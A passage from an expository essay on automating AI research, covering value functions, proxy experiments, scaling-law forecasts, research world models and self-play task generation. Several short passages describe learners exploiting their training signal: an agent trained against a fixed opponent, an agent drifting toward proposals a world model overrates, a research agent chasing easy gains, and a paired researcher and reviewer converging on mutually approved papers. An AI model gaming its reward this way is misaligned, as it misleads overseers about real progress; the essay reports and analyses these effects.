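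The longer a project's outcome is delayed, the more its value depends on work outside it. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Many geologists rejected the idea, partly because Wegener could not identify a force strong enough to move a continent. Important evidence came from magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, which Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained in 1963 as a record of new crust spreading outwards from underwater ridges. By about 1970 most geologists had accepted plate tectonics.

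A geologist who declined to work on continental drift in 1930 may have been wrong to doubt that continents move but right not to expect an answer within ten years, because further work with the instruments of the time was unlikely to settle the question. Over 40 years, though, the idea was one of the most valuable in geology. The magnetic surveys that helped to vindicate it relied on instruments that engineers had improved to hunt submarines. A description of Wegener's project written in 1930 could not have included those improvements.

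Patel's question of how anyone in 2015 could have recognized a paper on scaling laws raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a plot in 2015 had shown errors falling by 20% with every tenfold increase in computing power. A group that could afford ten times as much computing could expect a 20% reduction, while a company prepared to use a million times as much could expect 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%. The value of the plot therefore depended on how much companies would later spend, and they spent so much partly because of plots like this one.

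A reader in 2015 could still have tested the narrower claim that the curve would continue, by training a model ten times larger and checking whether its error fell on the extended line. This would have distinguished reliable curves from accidental ones, but many reliable curves never change a field.

Jang suggests using a difficult game as the final score for research, because building a very strong Go program probably required discovering deep learning. A game would be hard to cheat. But until about 2014, the strongest Go programs did not use deep networks, so ranking research by its results at Go would have favored other methods for decades.

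### Whether good objectives mislead

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that measuring progress towards an ambitious goal can prevent a search from reaching it. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Each run tried up to 250,000 networks, and those with better scores were more likely to be parents of new ones.

Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring a network. The first measured how close to the goal its robot finished. The second rewarded novelty regardless of the goal, measured as the average distance from the robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, including earlier ones in an archive. The third assigned scores at random.

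| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, while selecting robots by closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends near the goal. Robots that got stuck there scored better than robots that had begun to learn the long way round, so evolution kept the stuck ones.

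In the last row, novelty search did not do significantly better than the closeness score. Two walls had been removed, so a robot could leave the maze and keep reaching new places without learning to navigate. Research resembles this open maze in that a researcher can always run another experiment that is new but pointless.

However, closeness to the goal is not a value function. In this small maze, S is the start, G is the goal and # marks a wall:

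```
#########
#S..A#G.#
#.#####.#
#...B...#
#########
```

A is 2 squares from the goal in a straight line and B is 2.8, so A has the better closeness score. But a robot has to walk 14 squares to the goal from A and only 6 from B. If the robot knows the way and has ten steps left, the value of A is 0 and the value of B is 1. Moving from the start to A improves the closeness score from 5 to 2 but lengthens the remaining walk from 11 squares to 14.

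A true value function therefore gives credit to stepping stones, even those that look nothing like the goal. The maze experiments are strong evidence against scoring research by how closely it resembles the desired result, but not against learning values from how projects ended.

It is hard to get enough successful endings to learn from. In the hard maze, the closeness score produced only three successful runs from which a model could have learned what early progress looks like. Novelty search produced 39, and a value network trained on those might have guided later searches in similar mazes. For the most ambitious research goals, the early examples may likewise have to come from work people did out of curiosity or for another purpose.

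*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. Because a version's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement, the system judges each version by the combined performance of all its descendants. This measure is close to a value function, but it requires building the descendants first.

### Ways to make the value usable, and what each loses

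The simplest way to give an unfinished project a definite outcome is to fix a date, a budget and a measure of success. For example, a new training method either beats the current Go program in 60% of games by the end of June or it doesn't. This works well for algorithm discovery, because a computer can often score each candidate exactly. The drawback is that the measure ignores any results after June or outside Go.

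Since nobody can know a project's outcome in advance, the model also has to predict an average. Averages are especially hard to learn when most of the value comes from rare successes. Suppose each project in a field has a 1% chance of a result worth 1,000 and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value is 10, but an archive of 100 such projects has a 37% chance of containing no successes. A network trained on an archive without successes would learn that the projects are worthless.

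Comparing projects in pairs avoids the need for a common scale, and it is often easier to say which of two projects is better than to give each a number. But the better one may still not be worth pursuing, and a laboratory deciding whether to start anything needs to know that.

Another option is to replace the real outcome with something easier to count, such as citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* defines a paper's impact as the expected number of citations it will ever receive. Because that total could grow without limit, the training labels use citation counts up to a certain date. The data set consists of 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield and a similar time, excluding pairs whose counts differed by fewer than eight citations or by less than 30%.

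The best version of Scientific Judge identified the more cited paper in 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025. On biology preprints it scored 70.6%, compared with 65.0% for the same model without this training. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the more cited paper when shown the two papers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

These results show that a network can learn something stable about how research communities respond to papers, though the task is easier than judging an unfinished project. The 1,000 test pairs had even wider gaps than the training pairs, so none were close. The model read titles and abstracts of finished papers, and abstracts usually include the results. The citation counts for the 2025 papers were from July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication, whereas Wegener's idea would have needed half a century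 to be recognized.

The remaining repair is to predict only a narrow stage, such as whether a training run will fail or what the next experiment will show. Feedback then comes quickly, but a project can succeed at each stage and still not be good. MIRA's running score has this weakness, because the final evaluation uses different tests that the agent never sees. One policy trained on running scores from three kinds of task solved 63 formula-finding tasks in the final evaluation, compared with 50 without training. But when Samanta and colleagues trained the system on running scores from cause-and-effect tasks alone, the number of those tasks it solved fell from 76 to 48. Training on final success instead also lowered the number, to 56, so the running score cannot fully explain the drop.

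### Which research decisions have a usable value

How well these repairs work depends on the decision:

| Decision | Outcome to predict | Is the value usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to stop a training run early | The run's final score | Yes |
| Which experiment to run next in a project with a fixed measure and budget | Further improvement by the deadline | Yes, for a given team or agent |
| Whether to test a doubtful assumption | Change in the project's chance of success | Yes, but without the benefit to others |
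| Whether to start a six-month project | Success by a set date | Roughly, if there are many similar projects |
| Which field or long-term idea to pursue | Influence over decades | No |

For the first three decisions, a laboratory can specify the outcome in advance and collect many examples, so a value network has a well-defined target to learn. A six-month project is a borderline case. It has a value once the laboratory has fixed the team, the deadline and the measure of success, but most laboratories have too few comparable projects to estimate that value well.

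A model could still predict a whole field's citations or funding over the next few years, and the forecast might be useful. It would not measure the field's worth, because the people, tools and standards that will determine that worth do not exist yet. A laboratory cannot avoid this problem by making a long series of short-term decisions. If geologists had reviewed continental drift every six months from 1912 and continued only when they expected a clear result by the next review, they would probably have dropped it long before the evidence from the ocean floor arrived.

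## What could replace known rules and cheap simulation

Even where a research decision has a usable value, a program still needs a way to learn it. AlphaGo Zero learned from simulated moves, and each simulation took only about a quarter of a millisecond. Silver and colleagues ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its 4.9 million training games, which comes to more than a trillion at about 150 moves per game.

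AI experiments take far longer to run than game simulations. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about 65 hours each. Attempts to speed up a finished model took 16 hours on average, while training a model with 7 billion parameters to write better code took 407. AlphaGo Zero completed a search of 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, but a search that tried 1,600 average AI experiments before choosing one would need about 104,000 processor-hours, or 12 years on a single processor.

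### How MuZero learned the rules

DeepMind's MuZero showed that a program can search without being given the rules. AlphaZero's search relied on the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognize the end of the game. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero instead uses three learned functions:

- The representation function turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
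- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value.

To look two moves ahead, MuZero applies the representation function once to the real position, the dynamics function once for each move, and the prediction function to evaluate the result. Training compares only the predicted rewards, move probabilities and values, up to five steps ahead, with what happened in the real game and what the search recommended, so the hidden state doesn't have to describe the board. A similar model for research could predict whether an experiment will help without predicting every number in its logs.

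MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero at Go, using 800 simulations per move, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. But it learned from an almost unlimited supply of real play. For board games, its training drew on the latest million games. For each Atari game, it used 20 billion frames, more than ten years of continuous play. A second version used only 200 million frames, about 39 days, by searching old games again with the latest network. Its median score, measured against human testers, was 731%, compared with 2,041% for the full version.

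A learned model is also less reliable away from its training data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero's predictions with real results in three simple games. The more a policy differed from those that had collected the data, the less accurately the model predicted its results. These errors did limited harm in MuZero's own search, because the move probabilities kept the search close to familiar actions.

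### Small experiments as forecasts of large ones

The oldest substitute for a costly experiment is a *proxy experiment*, a smaller or shorter one run to predict its result. Developers of language models rely on scaling laws to do this. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *A*/*C*^*α* + *E*

where *L* is the loss (the model's average error in predicting text), *C* is the amount of computing, and the developer estimates *A*, *α* and *E* from small runs.

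Suppose three training runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.80, 3.40 and 3.08. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. If the pattern continues, three more tenfold increases will lower it by 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16, so a run with 100,000 units should reach about 2.46. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute.

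Such forecasts are sensitive to noise. If the middle run had reached 3.41 instead of 3.40, the same calculation would predict 2.36, so the forecast error would be about nine times the measurement error. Developers can reduce this sensitivity by fitting the curve to many runs.

Often a developer only needs to know which of several options will be best at full size. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small models predict this for 25 collections of training text. Models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, were trained on each collection. Models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections in the same order as the largest models did, with roughly 2% of the computing. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws did no better for the same amount of computing.

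The accuracy of these forecasts depended heavily on the test. Very small models were enough to predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, forecasts did not do much better than guessing unless they used billion-parameter models that were at least partly trained. Forecasts often improved when they used the probability a small model gave to the correct answer instead of the number of questions it got right, because that probability can rise long before the model starts answering correctly. With such measures, rankings on several tests, including two programming tests, became more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the computing.

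### How a small experiment can pick the wrong winner

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a minor change in training settings can reverse a ranking of datasets. They compared DCLM, a public collection of web text, with a version that removed duplicates more strictly, and trained a 125-million-parameter model on each at two similar learning rates. DCLM gave better results at the lower rate, both in predicting text and on five benchmarks, but the stricter version did better at the slightly higher rate.

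Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate *η*, the step lowers the loss on test data by approximately

*ηa* − ½*η*²*b*

Here *a* measures how well the direction of the step suits the test data, and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction. If *b* is large, a big step overshoots. Take two invented collections, A with *a* = 3 and *b* = 20, and B with *a* = 2 and *b* = 10:

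| Learning rate | Improvement with A | Improvement with B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.020 | A |
| 0.18 | 0.216 | 0.198 | A |
| 0.22 | 0.176 | 0.198 | B |
| Best rate for each (0.15 for A, 0.20 for B) | 0.225 | 0.200 | A |

A developer who tested both collections at a learning rate of 0.22, to treat them equally, would choose B. But the team that trains the full-sized model will tune the learning rate to the data, and A is better once the rate is tuned for each. Repeating the small test would not reveal the mistake, because the error is the same every time.

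Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend running the small test at a tiny learning rate, where *b* hardly matters. Across 23 collections, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from separately tuned models with a billion parameters. They also prove that the method works for a simplified kind of network, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general. If *b* were 8 for collection B, B's best improvement would be 0.25, making it the better choice, but the test would still rank A higher.

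*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out that small runs alone cannot show whether their results carry over to a larger scale. Proxy experiments can therefore reduce the number of large runs but not eliminate them, because someone still has to check the results at the larger scale. A proxy can also leave out the problem under study. A developer who suspects that early resignation is harming a Go program could test the remedy with less compute on a 9×9 board, but games there are much shorter, so the harm might not appear.

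### Predicting results without an experiment

Predicting a result without running anything is faster still. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same paper and asked language models which one won on more benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool that found related papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Training it only on examples of its own written reasoning that had led to the right answer did not help. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was often unsound even when the answer was correct.

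They also gave 45 difficult pairs on language models to human specialists. The majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 pairs, and the trained model on 29. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to trust the specialists' quick judgment on such questions. The model's accuracy was 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training.

A choice between two ideas doesn't show how much better one of them is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict how much an idea would change a program's score. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to programs for eight data-science competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new scores from the task, the existing code, the idea and the code change.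 The best, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an *R*² of 0.49, meaning that its predictions and the actual changes in score shared about half of their variation. It predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas.

If predicted and real effects both follow a bell curve, an *R*² of 0.49 is enough for the idea with the highest prediction to achieve, on average, 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average idea. Measure each effect in standard deviations from its average. The correlation between predicted and real effects is √0.49 = 0.7, so an idea predicted to be *x* standard deviations above average is really 0.7*x* above average, on average. Among ten ideas, the highest prediction is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average, so the idea with that prediction has an average real effect of 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08. The truly best of the ten typically has an effect of 1.54. The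 ratio is the same for any number of ideas.

This advantage is relative to the average idea, which may do harm. If the average idea lowers the score by half a standard deviation, the chosen idea raises it by 0.58 and the best by 1.04, so the chosen idea achieves only 56% of the possible improvement. The calculation also fails in fields where a few rare successes matter more than everything else, because effects there do not follow a bell curve.

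Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated large effects. Opus 5.5 predicted 0.61 standard deviations of change for each standard deviation of real change. An uncertain forecaster should underestimate large effects somewhat. For example, someone who cannot tell the ideas apart should predict the average for all of them, which will be too low for every large effect. For a well-calibrated forecaster, this slope equals *R*², which would be 0.49 here, so Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too extreme. When it predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.49/0.61 = 0.8. A laboratory should still expect such a model to forecast few breakthroughs, even when the candidates include one.

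Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 reached an *R*² of 0.94 in a competition to detect abusive comments but 0.39 in one to identify dog breeds. A laboratory would have to run some experiments on a new task to know how far to trust the model there.

### What past experiments add

A *research world model* predicts the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Wang, Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as one and tested how much its predictions improved when it read records of earlier experiments. Each record described the starting system, the change made to it and the measured gain. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the experiments matches the real order and 0 if the two are unrelated.

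The average rank correlation across five research settings rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with records from the same setting. The records also helped the model choose experiments. When it picked three of 16 candidates, the gain it missed by overlooking the best one fell by 58% on average.

Records from other settings also helped, though less. The team gave the model 244 records from four settings in which small language models learn to predict text, then tested it on a fifth such setting. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

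Such records can mislead, because the context of a change can matter more than its similarity to past changes. Switching to Muon, a method of adjusting a network's weights during training, had improved results in several settings. A simple statistical predictor, which averages the results of the most similar past changes, therefore forecast a gain of 0.018 for a variant of Muon in a setting called Nanochat. The variant instead produced a loss of 0.036. Nanochat already used Muon, so the variant was replacing a version that worked well. Opus 5, which had a description of the starting system but no records, predicted a loss of 0.035.

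Extra thinking helped much less than records did. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. The weakest of 13 language models with records did better than the strongest without them. Longer analysis did raise Opus 5.5's *R*² from 0.35 to 0.49 in the competitions that Bansal and colleagues studied, but the model had no records there.

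### Training an agent on predicted results

Predictions can also replace experiments in training the agent that proposes them. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called World Model RL (WMRL), in which RL stands for reinforcement learning. The agent writes programs for data-science competitions, and running each program takes time on its own machine. WMRL avoids most of these runs:

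1. The agent writes a group of solutions to the same task.
2. A fixed copy of the original language model reads each solution and predicts its score, between 0 and 1.
3. For about 10% of the groups, the computer also runs the solutions and records their real scores.
4. From these pairs of scores, the method learns a curve that converts predicted scores into more realistic ones, and applies it to all the groups.
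5. Training makes solutions that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Groups with real scores get more weight.

Yang and colleagues describe the predicted score *r̂* of a solution as

*r̂* = *r* + *b* + *ξ*

where *r* is the real score. The bias *b* is the error that would remain if the model rated the same solution many times and averaged its ratings. The noise *ξ* is the part that would average out. If *B* is the largest possible bias and *σ* the largest standard deviation of the noise, then after *T* training steps the agent's distance from the best achievable score is at most

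*ε*(*T*) + O(*B*²) + O(*σ*²)

The first term is the limit for training on real scores. Smaller training steps reduce the effect of the noise, but neither smaller steps nor longer training removes the effect of the bias.

If the model overrates every solution in a group by 0.1, the group's average also rises by 0.1 and training is unaffected. Errors do harm when they favor one solution over another, and the curve in step 4 can only partly correct these because it never reverses the order of two predictions. Suppose solutions like A get a predicted score of 0.9 but really score 0.4, while solutions like B get 0.6 and really score 0.6. With equal numbers of each, the curve converts both predictions to 0.5. Training then no longer favors A, but it doesn't favor B either. The preference for B has to come from the real runs, which get more weight when the predictions become less accurate.

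Yang and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters:

| How the agent was trained | Processor-hours (4B / 9B) | Average percentile in new competitions (4B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|
| All solutions run | 883 / 1,174 | 15.2 / 18.8 |
| Predicted scores only | 269 / 330 | 12.9 / 16.1 |
| WMRL | 286 / 349 | 16.4 / 21.6 |

WMRL used less than a third as much computing as ordinary training, and its agents did at least as well. The small share of real runs added about 6% to the computing needed to train on predictions alone, but raised the larger agent's result from 16.1 to 21.6. Mixing real and predicted scores without the curve or the extra weight gave 16.8.

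### Why the checks must follow the agent

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to more costly experiments. Its system, LM2LM, trains a language model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. Lin and colleagues estimate that scoring 25,600 proposals with real runs, at 45 processor-hours each, would take 1.15 million processor-hours and cost over $16 million. A research world model scored the proposals instead, using 100 past experiments.

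At three points in training, the team ran some of the current proposals that the world model rated highest and added the results to its records. LM2LM used 200 real experiments in total. On new tasks, its proposals improved on the standard recipe by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol, a stronger general model, improved on it by 0.007, and proposals from the untrained proposer made results worse.

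Lin and colleagues also trained a version whose world model never received new results. Early in training, this world model ordered 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. After 128 training steps it ordered only 37% correctly, which is worse than guessing, because training had shifted the agent towards proposals that the world model overrated. One of these was a change to the optimizer in Nanochat. The world model predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on a standardized scale, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. Without new results, the share of Nanochat proposals with this change grew from 30% to 79%. In LM2LM, the first round of checks tested the change, and its share fell to 8%.

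Which proposed experiments the team checked mattered as much as how many it checked. When the team checked randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the average improvement fell from 0.017 to 0.011. In Go, self-play automatically checks the moves a program rates highly.

LM2LM made about 24,600 predictions in 96 training steps, or roughly 120 for each real experiment. AlphaGo Zero ran about 240,000 simulations for each finished game. Unlike those simulations, LM2LM's predictions did not follow exact rules, and LM2LM needed real results far more often.

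In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a program would print, including error messages and its final score, and used it to decide when a real run was necessary. They trained it on the records of 497,056 programs for 17 competitions. On new programs for the same competitions, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models they tested.

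An agent guided by these predictions runs a program only if the predictor's confidence is low or it predicts a new best score. This saved 30–40% of the running time compared with running every selected program, with broadly similar results. The predictor was weakest at recognizing programs that would exceed the time limit, and those programs waste the most time.

About 59% of the programs in the training records had crashed or run out of time. These records include the kind of failed attempts that Tao complains are rare in the mathematical literature, because a computer saves failures as easily as successes. But few kinds of research have half a million past attempts to learn from. MLE-World's accuracy also dropped to 53.3% on three competitions that were not in the training data.

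### What these predictors leave fixed

Each of these systems works within limits that people set beforehand:

| Work | Result to predict | Setting | Changes considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Winner on most benchmarks | Published comparisons | Two described methods |
| Bansal and colleagues | Competition score | Eight competitions | Edits to an existing program |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Gain over a starting system | Nine AI research settings | Edits to that system |
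| Yang and colleagues | Competition score | Data-science competitions | Complete programs |
| Lin and colleagues | Loss of a trained model | Eight families of language models | Edits to a training recipe |
| Ko and colleagues | Printed output and score | 17 competitions | Complete programs |

The fixed measure makes the predictions testable, but it gives no credit to a failed experiment that rules out a wrong hypothesis.

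A less obvious restriction is that Wang, Liu and colleagues compare every experiment in a setting with the same original system. In an ongoing project, a successful change becomes part of the system, and the next change has to improve on the updated system. The case of Muon shows how much this matters. Wang, Liu and colleagues' longest test ran for eight rounds, and the best gain found was 15.8% higher with records from the same setting, but every experiment still started from the original system.

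In MuZero's terms, most of these predictors estimate the reward for the next action but not the next state. They can help choose one experiment, but not plan a sequence in which each result affects what to try next. MLE-World comes closest to supporting this kind of planning, because an agent can revise a program in response to a predicted error message and then get another prediction.

Restricting the possible changes makes research more like Go, where the rules determine every legal move. LM2LM can propose a new optimizer but not a better way to measure language models. Its world model also could not score such a proposal, because it predicts gains on the old measure.

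## What could replace the opponent

LM2LM and similar systems learn from tasks and measures that people chose beforehand. AlphaGo Zero needed no list of tasks, because playing against itself kept producing new ones at the right level of difficulty. Research has no such opponent, so something else has to supply the problems and make sure they are worth solving.

### What an equal opponent provides

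A game between equals needs no outside judge of quality, because the winner did better than the loser, even if both played badly.

The difficulty also rises with skill. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a negotiation game. A model playing against a recent version of itself won 52.3% of games early in training and 50.9% near the end. Another model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less, apparently because it had learned to exploit its opponent's weaknesses.

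The opponent also gives training a fixed target. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains that, by the minimax theorem, each player in a finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result, whatever the other does. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time guarantees a draw on average. Self-play doesn't always find such a strategy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, limits the proof that it does to games without hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can keep countering each other, moving from rock to paper to scissors and back. Even in Go, where the proof applies, KataGo's trouble with loops shows that a real network can remain far from the target.

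In cooperative games, self-play has no single target because the best choice depends on the partner. *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ. A program that practices with its own copy settles on one of the nine better levers and always scores 1 with that copy. But two programs trained separately will usually have settled on different levers, so their average score together is 1/9, or about 0.11. They would have scored 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever, but self-play trains them to avoid it because it scores less with a copy. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, two separately trained players who both play optimally do as well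 on average against each other as against their own copies.

More practice doesn't help, because neither player gains by switching levers alone. A research agent and a reviewing agent that share a reward for every approved paper would have the same problem. They could settle on any style of paper that both recognize, and nothing in their training would test whether another reviewer would approve those papers or whether an experiment would support their claims.

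One way to keep the opponent is to train on zero-sum games and hope the skills carry over, as Jang hopes they will from Go. In *SPIRAL*, this training raised a model with 4 billion parameters from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning tests, while imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it to only 39.7%. Working through cases one by one transferred well, appearing in 72% of the late game transcripts and 71% of the mathematics solutions, but calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the transcripts and only 28% of the solutions. A model with extensive prior training in reasoning gained only 1.4 points, so the games may mostly have brought out abilities that the weaker models already had.

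### Competing with one's own past scores

Many tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, have a score but no opponent. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) turned such tasks into contests by ranking an agent's result against its own results in other games.

Suppose a route counts as a win if it is shorter than at least 75 of the agent's last 100 routes. An agent that has stopped improving still wins about a quarter of the time, so each attempt gives about 0.8 bits of information. As the agent improves, the standard rises. An agent that tunes Go programs could likewise count an experiment as a win if its gain is in the top quarter of recent gains.

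This recreates the rising difficulty, but it needs a numerical score. It can also rank poor work highly because the task was easy, since even a poor route can be short when the cities are close together. A research agent could improve its rank by switching to projects where gains are easy.

### Problems that a program sets itself

Ranking past scores doesn't supply new problems either. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) considers two theorem-proving programs that compete on 100 theorems with known proofs and Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The programs would stop improving once they could prove the 100 theorems, because no small improvement would change their results on Goldbach's conjecture. The paper's proposed solution is to make inventing intermediate problems part of the game.

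This arrangement is called asymmetric self-play, because one player sets tasks and the other solves them. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trace it to work from 2017 on navigation and control. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays both roles:

1. As proposer, it looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes a short Python program with an input.
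2. The computer runs the program and records the output. It discards programs that crash, use unsafe functions or give different outputs when run twice.
3. As solver, the model has to work out a missing part: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself from several examples.
4. Python checks the answers, and the solver earns 1 for each correct one.
5. The proposer earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded. It earns nothing if *s* is 0 or 1.
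6. Training updates the model on both kinds of reward, and the loop starts again.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-made problems scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every practice task was about code. Larger models gained more. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model by 13.2.

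Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dropped the Python check and let the solver's own answers decide what was correct. They used two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver:

1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct.
2. If a share *p* of the answers match it, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.
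3. After some training, the Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The system keeps those where three to seven of the ten answers match.
4. The Solver trains on these questions and earns 1 for each answer that matches the vote. The next round starts with the improved Solver.

The Challenger's reward is highest when half the answers match, because the Solver learns by comparing its answers to the same question. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, there is nothing to compare. With *k* right answers, there are *k*(10 − *k*) pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which is 9 for *k* = 1, 21 for *k* = 3 and 25 for *k* = 5. If *p* is the share of right answers, the variation in the results is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = ½.

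The reward in *Absolute Zero* favors harder tasks. If each of *n* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the proposer's average reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where the last term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. The table uses eight attempts:

| Chance of success | *p*(1 − *p*) | Reward in *R-Zero* | Average reward in *Absolute Zero* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
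| 25% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Huang and colleagues support their choice with a proof that the Solver's distance from the best possible policy is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is only a lower bound, so a question solved a quarter of the time may still teach more than one solved half the time.

With *R-Zero*, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics tests. The same model reached 46.4 with the method from *Absolute Zero* and 45.0 with questions from an untrained Challenger, so training the Challenger accounted for about two-thirds of *R-Zero*'s gain. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it accounted for only about a third.

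### Why the gains level off

In a separate series of measurements, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.6 at the start and 48.1, 48.4, 49.1 and 46.5 after successive rounds. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth undid part of it. Smaller models peaked earlier.

One cause is that the labels get worse as the questions get harder. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o check samples of 200 questions, the Solver's majority answer was right for 79% after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The Challenger's reward makes this worse, because it is the same whether a question splits the Solver between two wrong answers or between a right answer and a wrong one.

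Bad labels cannot fully explain the decline. In a stricter check with Gemini, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% correct.

Loss of variety probably contributes. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the questions stop becoming more varied early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. Measures based on wording miss this, including the repetition penalty in *R-Zero*. The penalty still helps, since removing it lowered the score by more than three points, but a Challenger can avoid it by asking for the same method in different words. *SPICE* instead has the questioner draw on a large collection of documents, and reports larger gains than from self-play without outside material.

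Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared changes to the reward with changes to the rules for admitting tasks to training. Strict admission kept training stable under every reward they tried, even one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. Without strict admission, none of these rewards prevented collapse. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, giving the proposer access to correct answers even sped up the collapse, because the proposer's clean tasks let the solver settle faster on consistent but wrong answers.

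### Hard problems that teach nothing useful

Theorem proving avoids the problem of bad labels because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A program can therefore invent a statement, try to prove it and get a reliable label for the attempt. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a model to pose conjectures related to known theorems and to prove them. The model learned to pose conjectures from statements that it had proved, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.

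These conjectures gave the prover far more to learn from than the original problems did. At one stage, only 131 of 2.5 million attempted proofs of the unproved statements were correct, while the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures. The system eventually proved 28.5% of a large collection of statements. The best earlier result, from expert iteration without conjectures, was 13.2%.

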